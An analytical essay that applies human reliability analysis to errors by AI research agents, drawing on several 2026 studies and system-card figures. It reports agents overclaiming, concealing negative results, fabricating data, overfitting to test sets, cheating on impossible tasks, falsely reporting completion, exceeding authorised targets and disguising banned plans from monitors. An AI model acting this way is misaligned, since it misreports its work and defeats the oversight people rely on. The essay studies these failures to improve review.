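Sometimes an agent understands the task but does an easier one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a task that required learning from examples how to solve certain differential equations. For one equation, the agent found the exact solution in the task's README file, typed the formula into its program and never opened the training data. Its answers were nearly perfect, but it had learned nothing from the examples. The agent had written its reasoning in the log, so ignorance and forgetting don't explain the choice. The nearest category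 in human reliability analysis is the violation. Typical evidence is a log entry in which the agent acknowledges the original requirement and then replaces it, often giving a practical reason such as a lack of time.

### How often agents leave the task

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research question behind a published study, but not its design or results, and checked whether they reached the same findings. The 30 core questions concern the behavior of language models. Four agents attempted each question three times, mostly in August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and on average 52% of the claims in its conclusions agreed with the published findings.

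The agents made most of their errors when planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer when writing or running the code. Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish two planning errors. In goal deviation, the agent plans to answer a different question. In method deviation, it uses a different method from the original researchers, for instance by leaving out an essential control.

One question was whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of certain races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes and then added a single label, so versions of the same note differed only in that label. According to Wang, Bai and colleagues, all four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues. Yet one agent, in a report they print in an appendix, describes redacting those clues first. A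 reader of that report alone could not tell whether the agent reported a step it had not carried out properly or the statement about all four agents is too broad.

Method deviation is weaker evidence of a misreading than goal deviation is. The agents never saw the original design, and a different one might answer the question just as well. A better indicator is the share of false claims that did not address the research question at all, which ranged from 11% for Claude Code to 48% for OpenHands, an open-source agent, running o4-mini. To express this as a share of all claims, an analyst can multiply it by the share of claims that were false:

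off-topic share of all claims ≈ (1 − share of claims that were correct) × off-topic share of false claims

For Claude Code this gives (1 − 0.52) × 0.11, or about 5%. Only 37% of the claims made by OpenHands with o4-mini were correct, and the same calculation gives about 30%. These figures are rough because the published shares of correct claims are averages over tasks.

Wang, Feng and colleagues studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They collected 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and divided each run into short segments, each with a single purpose. Language models proposed possible errors and human experts checked them. In total, 68% of the runs contained at least one error that affected the path to the answer.

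Their list of 18 faults has separate entries for misunderstanding a constraint, failing to check it, relaxing it, and drifting away from the goal. Problems with evidence and problems with constraints were the most common first errors. Missing evidence was the most frequent fault overall, but runs with a misunderstood or unchecked constraint were more likely to end in a wrong answer. A plausible reason is that an answer can be true even if it is poorly supported, but is correct only by luck if it answers the wrong question.

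### Conclusions broader than the evidence

An unsupported generalization can be too broad in its scope, too strong in what it asserts, or distorted by the selection of results.

In one FIRE-Bench run, an agent drew a conclusion that covered more cases than it had tested. It was investigating whether language models improve their answers by reviewing them, and it tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on 30 questions from each of three collections. GPT-4o's score on math questions rose from 63% to 97% after two reviews, and the agent recommended the technique for "stronger models", although GPT-4o was the only stronger model it had tested. GPT-4o's improvement was also suspect, because the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 83% on its first attempt. GPT-4o's low starting score may have come from a fault in how the agent's program read the answers.

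The scoring process then broadened the claim further. The agent had written that reviewing helped with "math (GSM8K) for a stronger model (gpt-4o)", where GSM8K is a set of school math problems. The program that extracted claims for scoring changed this to a benefit for "math tasks for stronger models", and the evaluators accepted the two versions as a match. A reviewing agent that works from a summary may therefore never see the original qualifications.

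Testing more prompts doesn't solve a problem of scope. A thousand prompts can establish precisely how a method affects one model and still reveal nothing about how much the effect varies between models. Suppose a method works in all n models of a random sample. At 95% confidence, the largest share of models in which it might still fail is:

maximum failure share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 95% with one model, 45% with five, and 26% with ten. Researchers rarely choose models at random, and they may have good theoretical reasons to expect similar results elsewhere. In that case, the conclusion depends on those reasons, so the report should give them.

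A conclusion can also be too strong, for example when an agent reports a correlation as a cause. One of the agents that Fei and colleagues studied counted how often three research topics appeared together in a collection of documents. It found 29 documents containing all three, compared with about 51 expected by chance, and concluded that this confirmed a gap in the field, with researchers studying the topics in isolation. The agent did not rule out another explanation, which is that narrow search terms often appear together less than expected by chance because each belongs to its own literature.

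Agents can also overstate how well they have checked a claim. In a run that Wang, Feng and colleagues describe, a helper agent reported that a historian had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad, but the log contains no searches that would support the count. The main agent adopted the claim and said it had verified every clue. Its final answer happened to be correct. Of the runs with correct answers, 37% contained an error, so a correct answer is limited evidence that the reasoning was sound.

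Selection distorts a conclusion when an agent tries something many times and reports the best result. If a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial, the chance that it appears to work at least once in k independent trials is:

1 − 0.95^k

This is 40% for ten trials and 64% for twenty. Fei and colleagues found an agent that submitted its work to the scoring service 128 times while adjusting its classifiers' thresholds. It kept the thresholds that scored best on test data it was supposed to treat as unseen. Much of its reported advantage therefore probably came from the adjustment.

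*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of repeated runs by coding agents, measured this kind of inflation by testing the agents' work on data from a later year. The gains were smaller than on the year used for tuning. A few attempts were enough to choose a good program, provided someone first excluded those that broke the rules. Ranking one combination of agent and model above another took tens of runs. Someone who needs a program can therefore reasonably pick the best of five, but the best score is a poor estimate of how well the agent usually does.

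Agents can also mistake random variation for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares agents' verdicts on 460 experiments with the logged results. Of the results that agents judged to be improvements, only 16% beat the run's previous best in a contest to train a small language model faster, and 29% did in a chip-design task. Some of the rest may have improved on an earlier version without setting a new best. Still, agents in the training contest built later experiments on 91% of their supposed improvements, so a misjudged result could affect much of the work that followed.

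Claims that are too broad or too strong usually resemble knowledge-based mistakes, because the agent writes what it meant to write but has reasoned badly from the evidence. Selective reporting is harder to classify. Suppose an agent runs an experiment ten times and reports only the one success. It has made a mistake if it took a lucky run for a real improvement, but it has done something closer to a violation if it knowingly left out the nine failures. The agent's comments on the failed runs, if the log contains any, help to distinguish the two.

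The form of the report may encourage broad claims. Fei and colleagues asked their agents for a one-sentence finding "that resolves the open question", although the agents were also told to hedge if the evidence was weak. An honest sentence might be "the question remains open", but that doesn't fit the request well. Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing also applies here, since a grader who prefers a clear finding gives agents a reason to supply one.

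### What Fei and colleagues found in 800 runs

Fei and colleagues built AutoResearchEval, a benchmark that covers research from the first idea to the finished paper. They started with 5,878 scientific papers and turned suitable ones into 100 tasks in seven fields. In 70 tasks, the agent received the accepted view of a subject and an unresolved question, with no score to guide it. The other 30 had a measurable target. Eight agents, each combining a different language model with one of three software frameworks, attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

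Experts read complete runs, including the code and data, and recorded whatever failures they saw. They grouped these into 45 patterns. Three experts then labeled 50 runs independently and revised the definitions over five rounds. Fei and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

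A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.85 in the final round. An agent running Claude Opus 5, which had access to the files and could run code, then labeled all 800 runs. Its agreement with the experts on the 50 runs was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript. About 85% of the labels the agent assigned were correct by the experts' judgment, and it found 81% of the labels the experts had assigned.

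The most common patterns were:

| What the agent did | Runs out of 800 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work and left it uncorrected | 660 | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that did not follow from its results | 620 | 77.5% |
| Wrote code that differed from the method it described | 577 | 72.1% |
| Relied on a shortcut or a circular test, such as one on data it had generated itself | 552 | 69.0% |
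| Chose a measure that did not reflect the research goal | 545 | 68.1% |
| Missed a fatal flaw when reviewing its work | 502 | 62.8% |
| Left out a limitation that undermined the findings | 498 | 62.2% |

Runs contained about 16 patterns on average, probably partly because of the labeling procedure. Fei and colleagues told the judging agent to describe 25 to 40 distinct problems in a typical run, and a program sent back analyses that listed too few. The human experts followed the same guidelines, so their agreement with the judge does not show that a less demanding reader would have found as many faults. Fei and colleagues also report agreement only for all patterns together, so the accuracy of any single row in the table is unknown.

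The row on poorly chosen measures is most relevant to misread specifications, but many of those cases may not be ordinary misreadings. In Fei and colleagues' example, the original paper measured prediction error, while the agent measured differences in how small firms adopt digital technology. The task description left out the original paper's results, so the agent may not have known which quantity the judge expected. Agents gradually drifted from the goal in only 62 runs. Agents that ended up on the wrong task had usually started on it, which suggests that a reviewer should check the plan before the experiments begin.

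A low fabrication rate also did not mean a low rate of overclaiming. Out of 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4.8 invented results in 3 and Qwen3.7-Max in 36. Exaggeration or concealment occurred in 86 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs and 80 of Qwen3.7-Max's, and no model had fewer than 69 such runs. Choosing a model that rarely makes up numbers may therefore do little to prevent sweeping conclusions.

Fei and colleagues conclude that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their claims against their findings, revise what doesn't hold up and question their methods. In one of their cases, on forecasting the energy needed for heating and cooling, the agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything and explained under 8% of the variation in the data. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding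 "uninterpretable". It then left the 22.4% in the opening of the abstract, although retraining the network or adding a simpler comparison would have taken little work.

There is strong evidence that agents leave known flaws in place, but the reason is less certain. Each agent was told to append a review naming the weakest point of its paper but, apart from a general request to hedge, was not explicitly told to fix it. Some agents may therefore have done roughly what they were told. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of uncorrected flaws, at 60%, but it also wrote superficial reviews three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8, so its lower rate may reflect finding fewer flaws.

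Fei and colleagues also attribute the problem to the models instead of the surrounding software, because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents. Their design cannot separate these two explanations, because each model ran in only one framework, six of the eight ran in Claude Code, and all of them worked through the same six stages. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether software could fix the problem, for example by refusing a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws in its own review.

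### What labels from agents' records add

Slips, lapses and mistakes describe how an action relates to an intention. The patterns in AutoResearchEval mostly describe how the plan relates to the code, the log to the paper, or the review to the abstract. An analyst can compare these parts of the record without deciding what a language model intended.

The patterns also cover what happens after an error. In the heating and cooling study, the neural network could have failed because of a slip in the code or a mistake in the design. Neither label describes the agent's later decision to publish a comparison it had called uninterpretable. An analyst who counts a flaw as caught because the agent's review mentions it will overestimate how many errors the agent corrects.

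In another pattern, a small mistake affects many results. An agent comparing weather forecasts divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), which looks like a slip in the human scheme. This made every reported forecast error about 41% too large, since √(240/121) is roughly 1.41. The comparisons between forecasting systems stayed the same, so the results looked reasonable and the agent's review missed the mistake.

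The patterns are less useful for calculating an error probability. The failed neural network alone could count as a missing comparison, ignored counterevidence, an exaggerated finding and an uncorrected flaw, so adding up the labels would count one problem several times. The percentages are also shares of runs, while a human error probability requires the number of opportunities for error. In FIRE-Bench, overly broad claims made up at most 13% of any agent's false claims, or about 6% of all its claims. This could still be consistent with exaggeration or concealment in 78% of the AutoResearchEval runs. If, for illustration, each claim has a 6% chance of being too broad and a paper makes 20 independent claims, about 71% of papers will contain at least one overly broad claim. FIRE-Bench also assigned each false claim to a single category, so its count of overly broad claims might omit those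 that also contradicted the published finding.

Labels that describe only what appears in the log also leave the remedy undecided. "The code differs from the plan" could describe a forgotten constraint or a deliberate shortcut, which need different repairs. The categories of human error are still useful here, as long as the log contains enough evidence to choose between them.

### Both errors in the deception report

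Suppose the researcher wanted the two models tested on held-out prompts, which the agent had not used in training, but the agent tests them on the training prompts. The deception rate is 30% for the model trained without the method and 8% for the model trained with it. On held-out prompts, the rates would have been 30% and 24% (all figures are illustrative). The second model does better on the training prompts because it has partly memorized how to respond to them. The agent copies all 40 numbers correctly and concludes that the method "makes language models less deceptive".

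A reviewer who sees only the report may not notice the wrong prompts, since the tables look the same either way. The evaluation script shows which file the agent used, and the rest of the log may show why. If the request mentioned only "the deception prompts", the agent probably made a reasonable guess, and the researcher should name the file next time. If the plan specified held-out prompts but the script loads the training file, the agent dropped a constraint, and checking the script against the request would have caught the error. If the log contains a note that the held-out prompts needed reformatting, followed by a decision to use the training prompts, a clearer request would not have helped. The researcher could instead have a separate program run the evaluation, so that the agent cannot choose the prompts.

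Even with corrected prompts, the conclusion would be too broad. The agent tested the method on one model, and it trained one copy with the method and one without. A second pair of copies, trained with different random seeds, might show a smaller difference or none. If the agent trained several pairs and reported only the best, the conclusion also has selection bias.

The reviewer can ask for a conclusion that states exactly what the agent tested, such as "In one model, on the prompts used for training, deception was 8% with the method and 30% without it." The data support that sentence. Unlike the original conclusion, it would also show a researcher who had asked about held-out prompts that the agent ran the wrong test.

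## Judging how closely agents' errors resemble human errors

Swain, Norman and Reason built their categories by studying people, and organizations designed most of their checks to catch people's errors. Hospital staff count surgical instruments because surgeons sometimes leave one inside a patient. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Schneier and Sanders (2025) use these examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* to argue that AI needs new safeguards. If agents err as people do, an analyst can reuse the human categories and expect familiar checks to work. Otherwise, a review that catches most human errors may miss most of an agent's.

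According to Schneier and Sanders, human errors can be anticipated because they cluster at the edges of what a person knows and increase with fatigue, and because someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. A reviewer who finds one mistake in a colleague's statistics therefore knows to check the rest of the statistics more closely. Language models' errors, they say, are scattered across topics and sound as confident as correct answers. Their January 2025 essay relies on examples instead of measurements. It also lists some similarities between people and models. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can people's answers to opinion polls. Researchers have since compared people and models on the same problems.

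### Reasoning errors that people and models share

The largest comparison, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), uses abstract puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers collected 6,261 different wrong answers from people and 4,166 from two language models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

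To find out what rule a solver had followed, the researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed small edits, and they kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the solver's wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the machine errors, so the findings apply only to those errors.

Both people and models oversimplified. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The difference was 5% when LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers. Among the models, the tendency was strongest in the least accurate configuration.

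People and models also both adopted rules that fit only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to color the least common shape red. Many people colored the rightmost shape instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the reproduced human errors fit some of the examples but not all. For the models, the share ranged from 20% in the least accurate configuration to 40% in the most accurate. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that seems good enough.

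A research agent does something similar when it finds an explanation for most of its results and stops checking, so the puzzles are relevant to unsupported generalizations. But a puzzle supplies all the evidence and has a known answer, whereas a researcher must decide what evidence to collect. LeGris and colleagues also filtered the human answers to concentrate on wrong ideas, leaving out many that probably came from errors in carrying out a correct idea, so the comparison covers mistakes much better than slips.

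They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, based on which operations the edits had added or removed. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers did better (68% to 77%) with the model configurations less accurate than people. With the two that were more accurate than people, they scored 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing. This is modest evidence of resemblance, because the classifiers used only a crude description of each error and the comparison covered just 56 puzzles.

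Some differences remained. Skipping a single drawing or coloring step accounted for about 12% of people's errors and 2% to 9% of models' errors. Models more often added unnecessary arithmetic. The difficulty of a puzzle for people was only weakly correlated with its difficulty for models (0.30 to 0.34). A reviewer who concentrates on the parts of a report that a person would find difficult may therefore miss a model's errors elsewhere.

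Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on short questions about everyday events. In one question, soup is on a table, somebody turns on the stove, and the solver must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, but did well when the soup was on the stove. People's accuracy across question categories correlated at 0.89 with the performance of the best-matching model, a small version of Google's Gemma. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors, since a second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again.

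The more capable models resembled people less, in that their answers were a poorer guide to which questions people found hard. These models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, answered 90% and 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for people. A strong model can miss different questions from people and still make similar kinds of errors, so this result need not conflict with the puzzle study, in which errors by the more accurate models were harder to tell from human ones. LeGris and colleagues used classifiers to compare the form of the wrong answers, while Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions caused difficulty.

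The soup question shows how a strong cue can override the facts. A research agent could make the same kind of error if a file's name is misleading about its contents. Two-choice questions can't show how often an agent makes this error when it has time to open the file and check.

The resemblance between agents' errors and human errors is also only partly reassuring. It means that the categories of human error fit agents, but a reviewer who tends to accept a rule that covers most of the evidence is less likely to notice when an agent does the same.

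### Differences in variety, confidence and typing

Models seem to make a narrower range of errors than people do. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 answers by language models to the same 14 math problems. They represented the meaning of each faulty passage as coordinates, so that similar errors lie close together. The average distance between an error and its nearest neighbors was 0.114 for the models and 0.176 for the students.

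This doesn't refute Schneier and Sanders, who were writing about which topics models get wrong, not the forms that errors take within one problem. If agents keep making the same few errors, reviewers could learn to look for them. Repetition also makes it more likely that two models share an error, so one might miss it when reviewing the other's work.

Other models graded the machine-written answers more accurately than the students' answers. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 13% of the machine-written answers and 29% of the students' answers. A reviewing agent may therefore judge another agent's work more accurately than its record on human work suggests. However, Gemini had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which the reviewer of a research report seldom has. Mao and colleagues also told every model to write as a student would, which may have made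 the errors more alike than they would be in research.

People often warn others of an error by sounding unsure. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks, and one of the tasks tested whether models do this too. In it, the model answers two-choice questions and rates its confidence in each answer. Hou and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). People scored 0.714 and models 0.573 on average. The models were less accurate than people (66% against 72%) but more confident (86% against 79%).

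The probabilities that models assigned to the two options were more informative than the confidence they stated. In the 41 models for which Hou and colleagues had enough data, the probabilities scored 0.763 and stated confidence scored 0.569 on the same questions. The stated ratings reflected little of the information in the probabilities. The gap between stated confidence and human confidence was small in the nine largest models, though the estimate was imprecise. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and answering a single trivia question is very different from reaching a conclusion that depends on hundreds of steps. Still, a reviewer has little reason to skip checking a claim because an agent sounds sure of it.

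Another of their tasks shows that a shared tendency can hide a large difference. The task is to read a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People and models both tend to report a match wrongly when the letter matches one in a nearby position instead. But when the letter matched nothing relevant, models reported a match 33% of the time and people 7%, even though the models could still see the earlier letters.

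People make typing errors that agents may largely avoid. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words in four languages. Five of the models were about as accurate as people overall. But some people mistyped the word, replaced "fomputer" with the real word "computer", or added a stray "yes". Pantelidou and colleagues report no typing errors by the models, although their sample of model answers includes two misspelled Greek words. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also much less capable than current ones.

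Writing one word is a little like copying one number into a table, and unlike most other parts of research. A model can't hit the wrong key, but it can take a value from the wrong file. Proofreading an agent's report for swapped digits may therefore find few of the wrong numbers.

### Why reviewers may miss more of an agent's errors

None of these tasks involves reviewing research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when agents study whether other AI systems are safe, reviewers will find the agents' errors harder to spot than human researchers' errors, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Much of this research depends on judgments that have no clear standard and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much a deception test reveals about a model's behavior in real use.

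They argue that agents will make unfamiliar errors, which they call "alien mistakes". They imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the test file scheming_test.py, which lets the model tell that it is being tested. Similarly, if the models in the deception example can see a file called deception_test.py, they may answer honestly because they recognize a test. All 40 numbers would still be accurate, and a reviewer who has never seen a person make this error might not look for it.

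An analyst could label this an error of commission afterward but would have trouble listing it beforehand. It is unknown how common such errors are, since Bowkis and colleagues give an example but don't estimate a rate. The puzzle study suggests that many errors of reasoning will look familiar. Unfamiliar errors can also become familiar, especially if agents repeat them as often as the models repeated their math errors.

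They also argue that training will tend to leave errors that reviewers overlook. Developers train models partly on human approval, and this optimization pressure discourages only the errors that people notice.

A calculation with illustrative figures shows what this does and doesn't imply. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors over many reports, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so 26 get through. Training then eliminates 72 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones:

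| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 74% | 33% |
| Errors that get through | 26 | about 19 |

Fewer errors now get through, but an analyst who assumed that reviewers still caught 74% of them would greatly overestimate the review. The reports would get worse only if training also turned obvious errors into subtle ones. In this example, more errors would get through than before if training disguised more than 8 of the 72 instead of eliminating them. For instance, an agent might learn to describe a failed control experiment vaguely instead of repeating it.

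Errors that survive this kind of training may be ordinary ones, such as overly broad conclusions, that reviewers have always missed in human papers. Human researchers also write to win reviewers' approval, so agents differ from them only in degree. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch, but they are mainly concerned about harder tasks in the future.

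### How far an objective benchmark helps

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner replied in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that some safety research can avoid this problem by using a benchmark to judge whether a method works. In their experiments, done through a fellowship program at Anthropic, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, in small open models. For all ten, the top-scoring method also did better than no training when tested on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

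The setup rules out several of the errors that could spoil the deception report. A separate program tests each trained model and records the score, so the agent can't copy the wrong number or choose easier prompts. The agent also has to describe its method before it sees any results, and another model rejects the method if the description doesn't match the code.

A benchmark can show that a score went up, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures deception and how widely the result applies. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so the scores themselves depend partly on fallible judgment.

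One of the study's results shows why interpretation still matters. Chen and colleagues say their methods largely preserve the models' general abilities, and every reported method passed a check for this. But scores for following instructions fell under all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. The methods still passed because the check used so few test questions that it could only detect a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Someone who read only that the methods had passed could easily overestimate how well they preserve the models' abilities.

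They also accept that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their reply to Bowkis and colleagues is therefore strong for the 40 numbers in the deception report but much weaker for the report's conclusion.

### Cheating and false reports as violations

Some agents break rules they appear to understand. Bowkis and colleagues cite two rates from system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples.

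Whether cheating counts as a violation depends on whether the agent treated the rule as binding. One way to investigate is to state the rule explicitly and see what changes. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, lists the results of doing this with five Claude models. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the cheating that the instruction removed:

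| Model | Cheating with no added instruction | Cheating when told not to | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 47% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 17% |

If a model stops cheating when told not to, it may originally have understood the task as passing the tests by any means, which would be closer to misreading the specification. Cheating that continues despite a clear ban better fits the definition of a violation. The exact cheating rates are uncertain because each figure seems to come from only about 40 attempts, given that all the rates are multiples of 2.5%. With 5 cheats in 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 26%.

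An instruction not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 cheated on 24% of impossible computer-use tasks without such an instruction and on 32% with it.

Classifying a false report of completion requires comparing the report with the log. Suppose the agent in the deception example reports that all 40 test runs finished when two had crashed. If it had read the error messages and acknowledged the crashes in its notes, the report looks like a violation. If it never opened the output of the crashed runs, the report is closer to a confabulation.

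Rates for other models vary enormously:

- Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.4 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 7% of samples, compared with 29% for its successor GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 65.2% of the time in one test, and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).
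- GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels 0.17% of the time in a simulated research task that Apollo Research set, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*.

The result of zero for GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't mean the model never breaks rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

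Much of the variation comes from the choice of task. Evaluators use impossible tasks to tempt agents to cheat, while most real work can be completed honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included making up research results. The chance that an agent will cheat on a particular research project depends on how often the project leaves it with no honest way to succeed, so neither this figure nor the 45% for Opus 4.7 gives that chance.

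Human reliability analysis can accommodate some of this behavior, since THERP counts well-meant shortcuts as errors. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, of which a monitoring system flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An analyst could perhaps treat that as a misguided shortcut. In eight cases, though, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan, which is hard to reconcile with Bell and Swain's assumption of good faith.

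THERP assumes that people act in good faith, so it does not count acts such as falsifying results as errors, and its tables give no rate for them. The lack of an entry does not mean that the probability is zero.

Borrowing a rate for deliberate acts from another setting is also risky, because the rate depends on what the agent stands to gain and how likely it is to be caught. An operator will probably misread a meter about as often whether or not a supervisor checks the reading later, so the analyst can multiply the chance of a misreading by the chance that the supervisor misses it. But an agent that intends to cheat can adapt to the reviewer. A stricter review may discourage it or lead it to hide the cheating better, so the chance that it cheats and the chance that the reviewer misses it are not independent. The analyst would have to test the agent and the reviewer together and report the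 resulting rate alongside the estimate for honest errors.

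## Setting a base error rate

After listing the errors that could occur at each step, the analyst gives each one a base rate, the probability that it occurs whether or not anyone corrects it. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who has a 0.01 chance of inserting the car key upside down. Someone who starts the car three times a day will do this about once a month. The driver always notices and turns the key over, so the error does no harm, but its base rate is still 0.01.

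The analyst can usually look up human error rates in the handbook, but for an AI agent has to borrow a human rate or measure a new one.

### Finding a rate in the handbook

In Bell and Swain's procedure, the analyst finds the right entry by deciding first what kind of task it is, such as operating valves, following a written procedure or checking a colleague's work, and then whether the error is an omission or a commission. The handbook groups omissions by the kind of instruction the operator is following and commissions by the kind of equipment. If no entry fits, the analyst has to estimate a rate from the details of the task.

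Each entry gives a median and an error factor, which expresses the uncertainty. These are four of the handbook's entries:

| Error | Median | Error factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading an analog meter | 0.003 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong control from a group that only labels tell apart | 0.003 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
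| Leaving out a step in a long written procedure with boxes to check off | 0.003 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.009 |

Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying it by the same factor gives the 95th. For the analog meter, 0.003 ÷ 3 = 0.001 and 0.003 × 3 = 0.009, so 90% of the plausible values lie between 0.001 and 0.009.

The handbook usually treats a rate as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The rate itself then has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median:

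σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. An error factor of 3 gives σ = 0.668 and a mean of about 0.0038. An analyst would therefore expect about 3.8 errors in 1,000 readings, rather than the 3 implied by the median. With an error factor of 10, the mean would be 2.7 times the median.

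Swain and Guttmann chose the width of the 90% range partly by judgment, to cover their own uncertainty about the true rate as well as differences between people and in working conditions. The range is therefore not a margin of error calculated from a sample.

The analyst also has to decide how many opportunities for error a step contains. In Bell and Swain's worked example of a small coolant leak, an operator must close four dampers using switches on the wall of a ventilation room. Bell and Swain count only one possible omission, because an operator who forgets the step will forget all four switches. But they count four possible selection errors, because the wall holds dozens of similar switches and the operator could confuse any of the four with another.

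The same question arises with the agent in the deception example. The 40 numbers are 40 opportunities for error only if the agent types them one at a time. If it writes a program that fills the table from a single file, it may have only one opportunity for error, but choosing the wrong file would make all 40 numbers wrong.

### Where the handbook's rates came from

Swain and Guttmann ranked their sources by relevance. Operating nuclear plants came first, followed by plant simulators, chemical plants and similar industries, and comparable industrial and military work. Laboratory experiments with artificial tasks came last. The more relevant sources tended to have less data. US plants reported safety incidents, but the reports left out errors that somebody had corrected in time and didn't record how often people had done the same task correctly.

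Swain and Guttmann therefore adapted rates from other settings. For analog meters, they started with an experiment in which British naval petty officers read dials aloud and made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. The experimenters counted any reading off by more than one digit as an error, which is stricter than most plant work requires. Another study had found that doubling the tolerance cut errors by more than a factor of ten. Swain and Guttmann reduced the rate to 0.0024 on that basis, then raised it to 0.003 to allow for operators who read meters from farther away.

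Judgment affected this calculation more than sampling error did. With 60 errors in 2,520 readings, sampling error puts the petty officers' true rate between about 0.018 and 0.030, but the adjustment for tolerance divided the estimate by ten. Swain and Guttmann mention earlier researchers who made an even larger adjustment, multiplying laboratory rates by 0.008, a 125-fold reduction, to estimate error rates for certain maintenance tasks.

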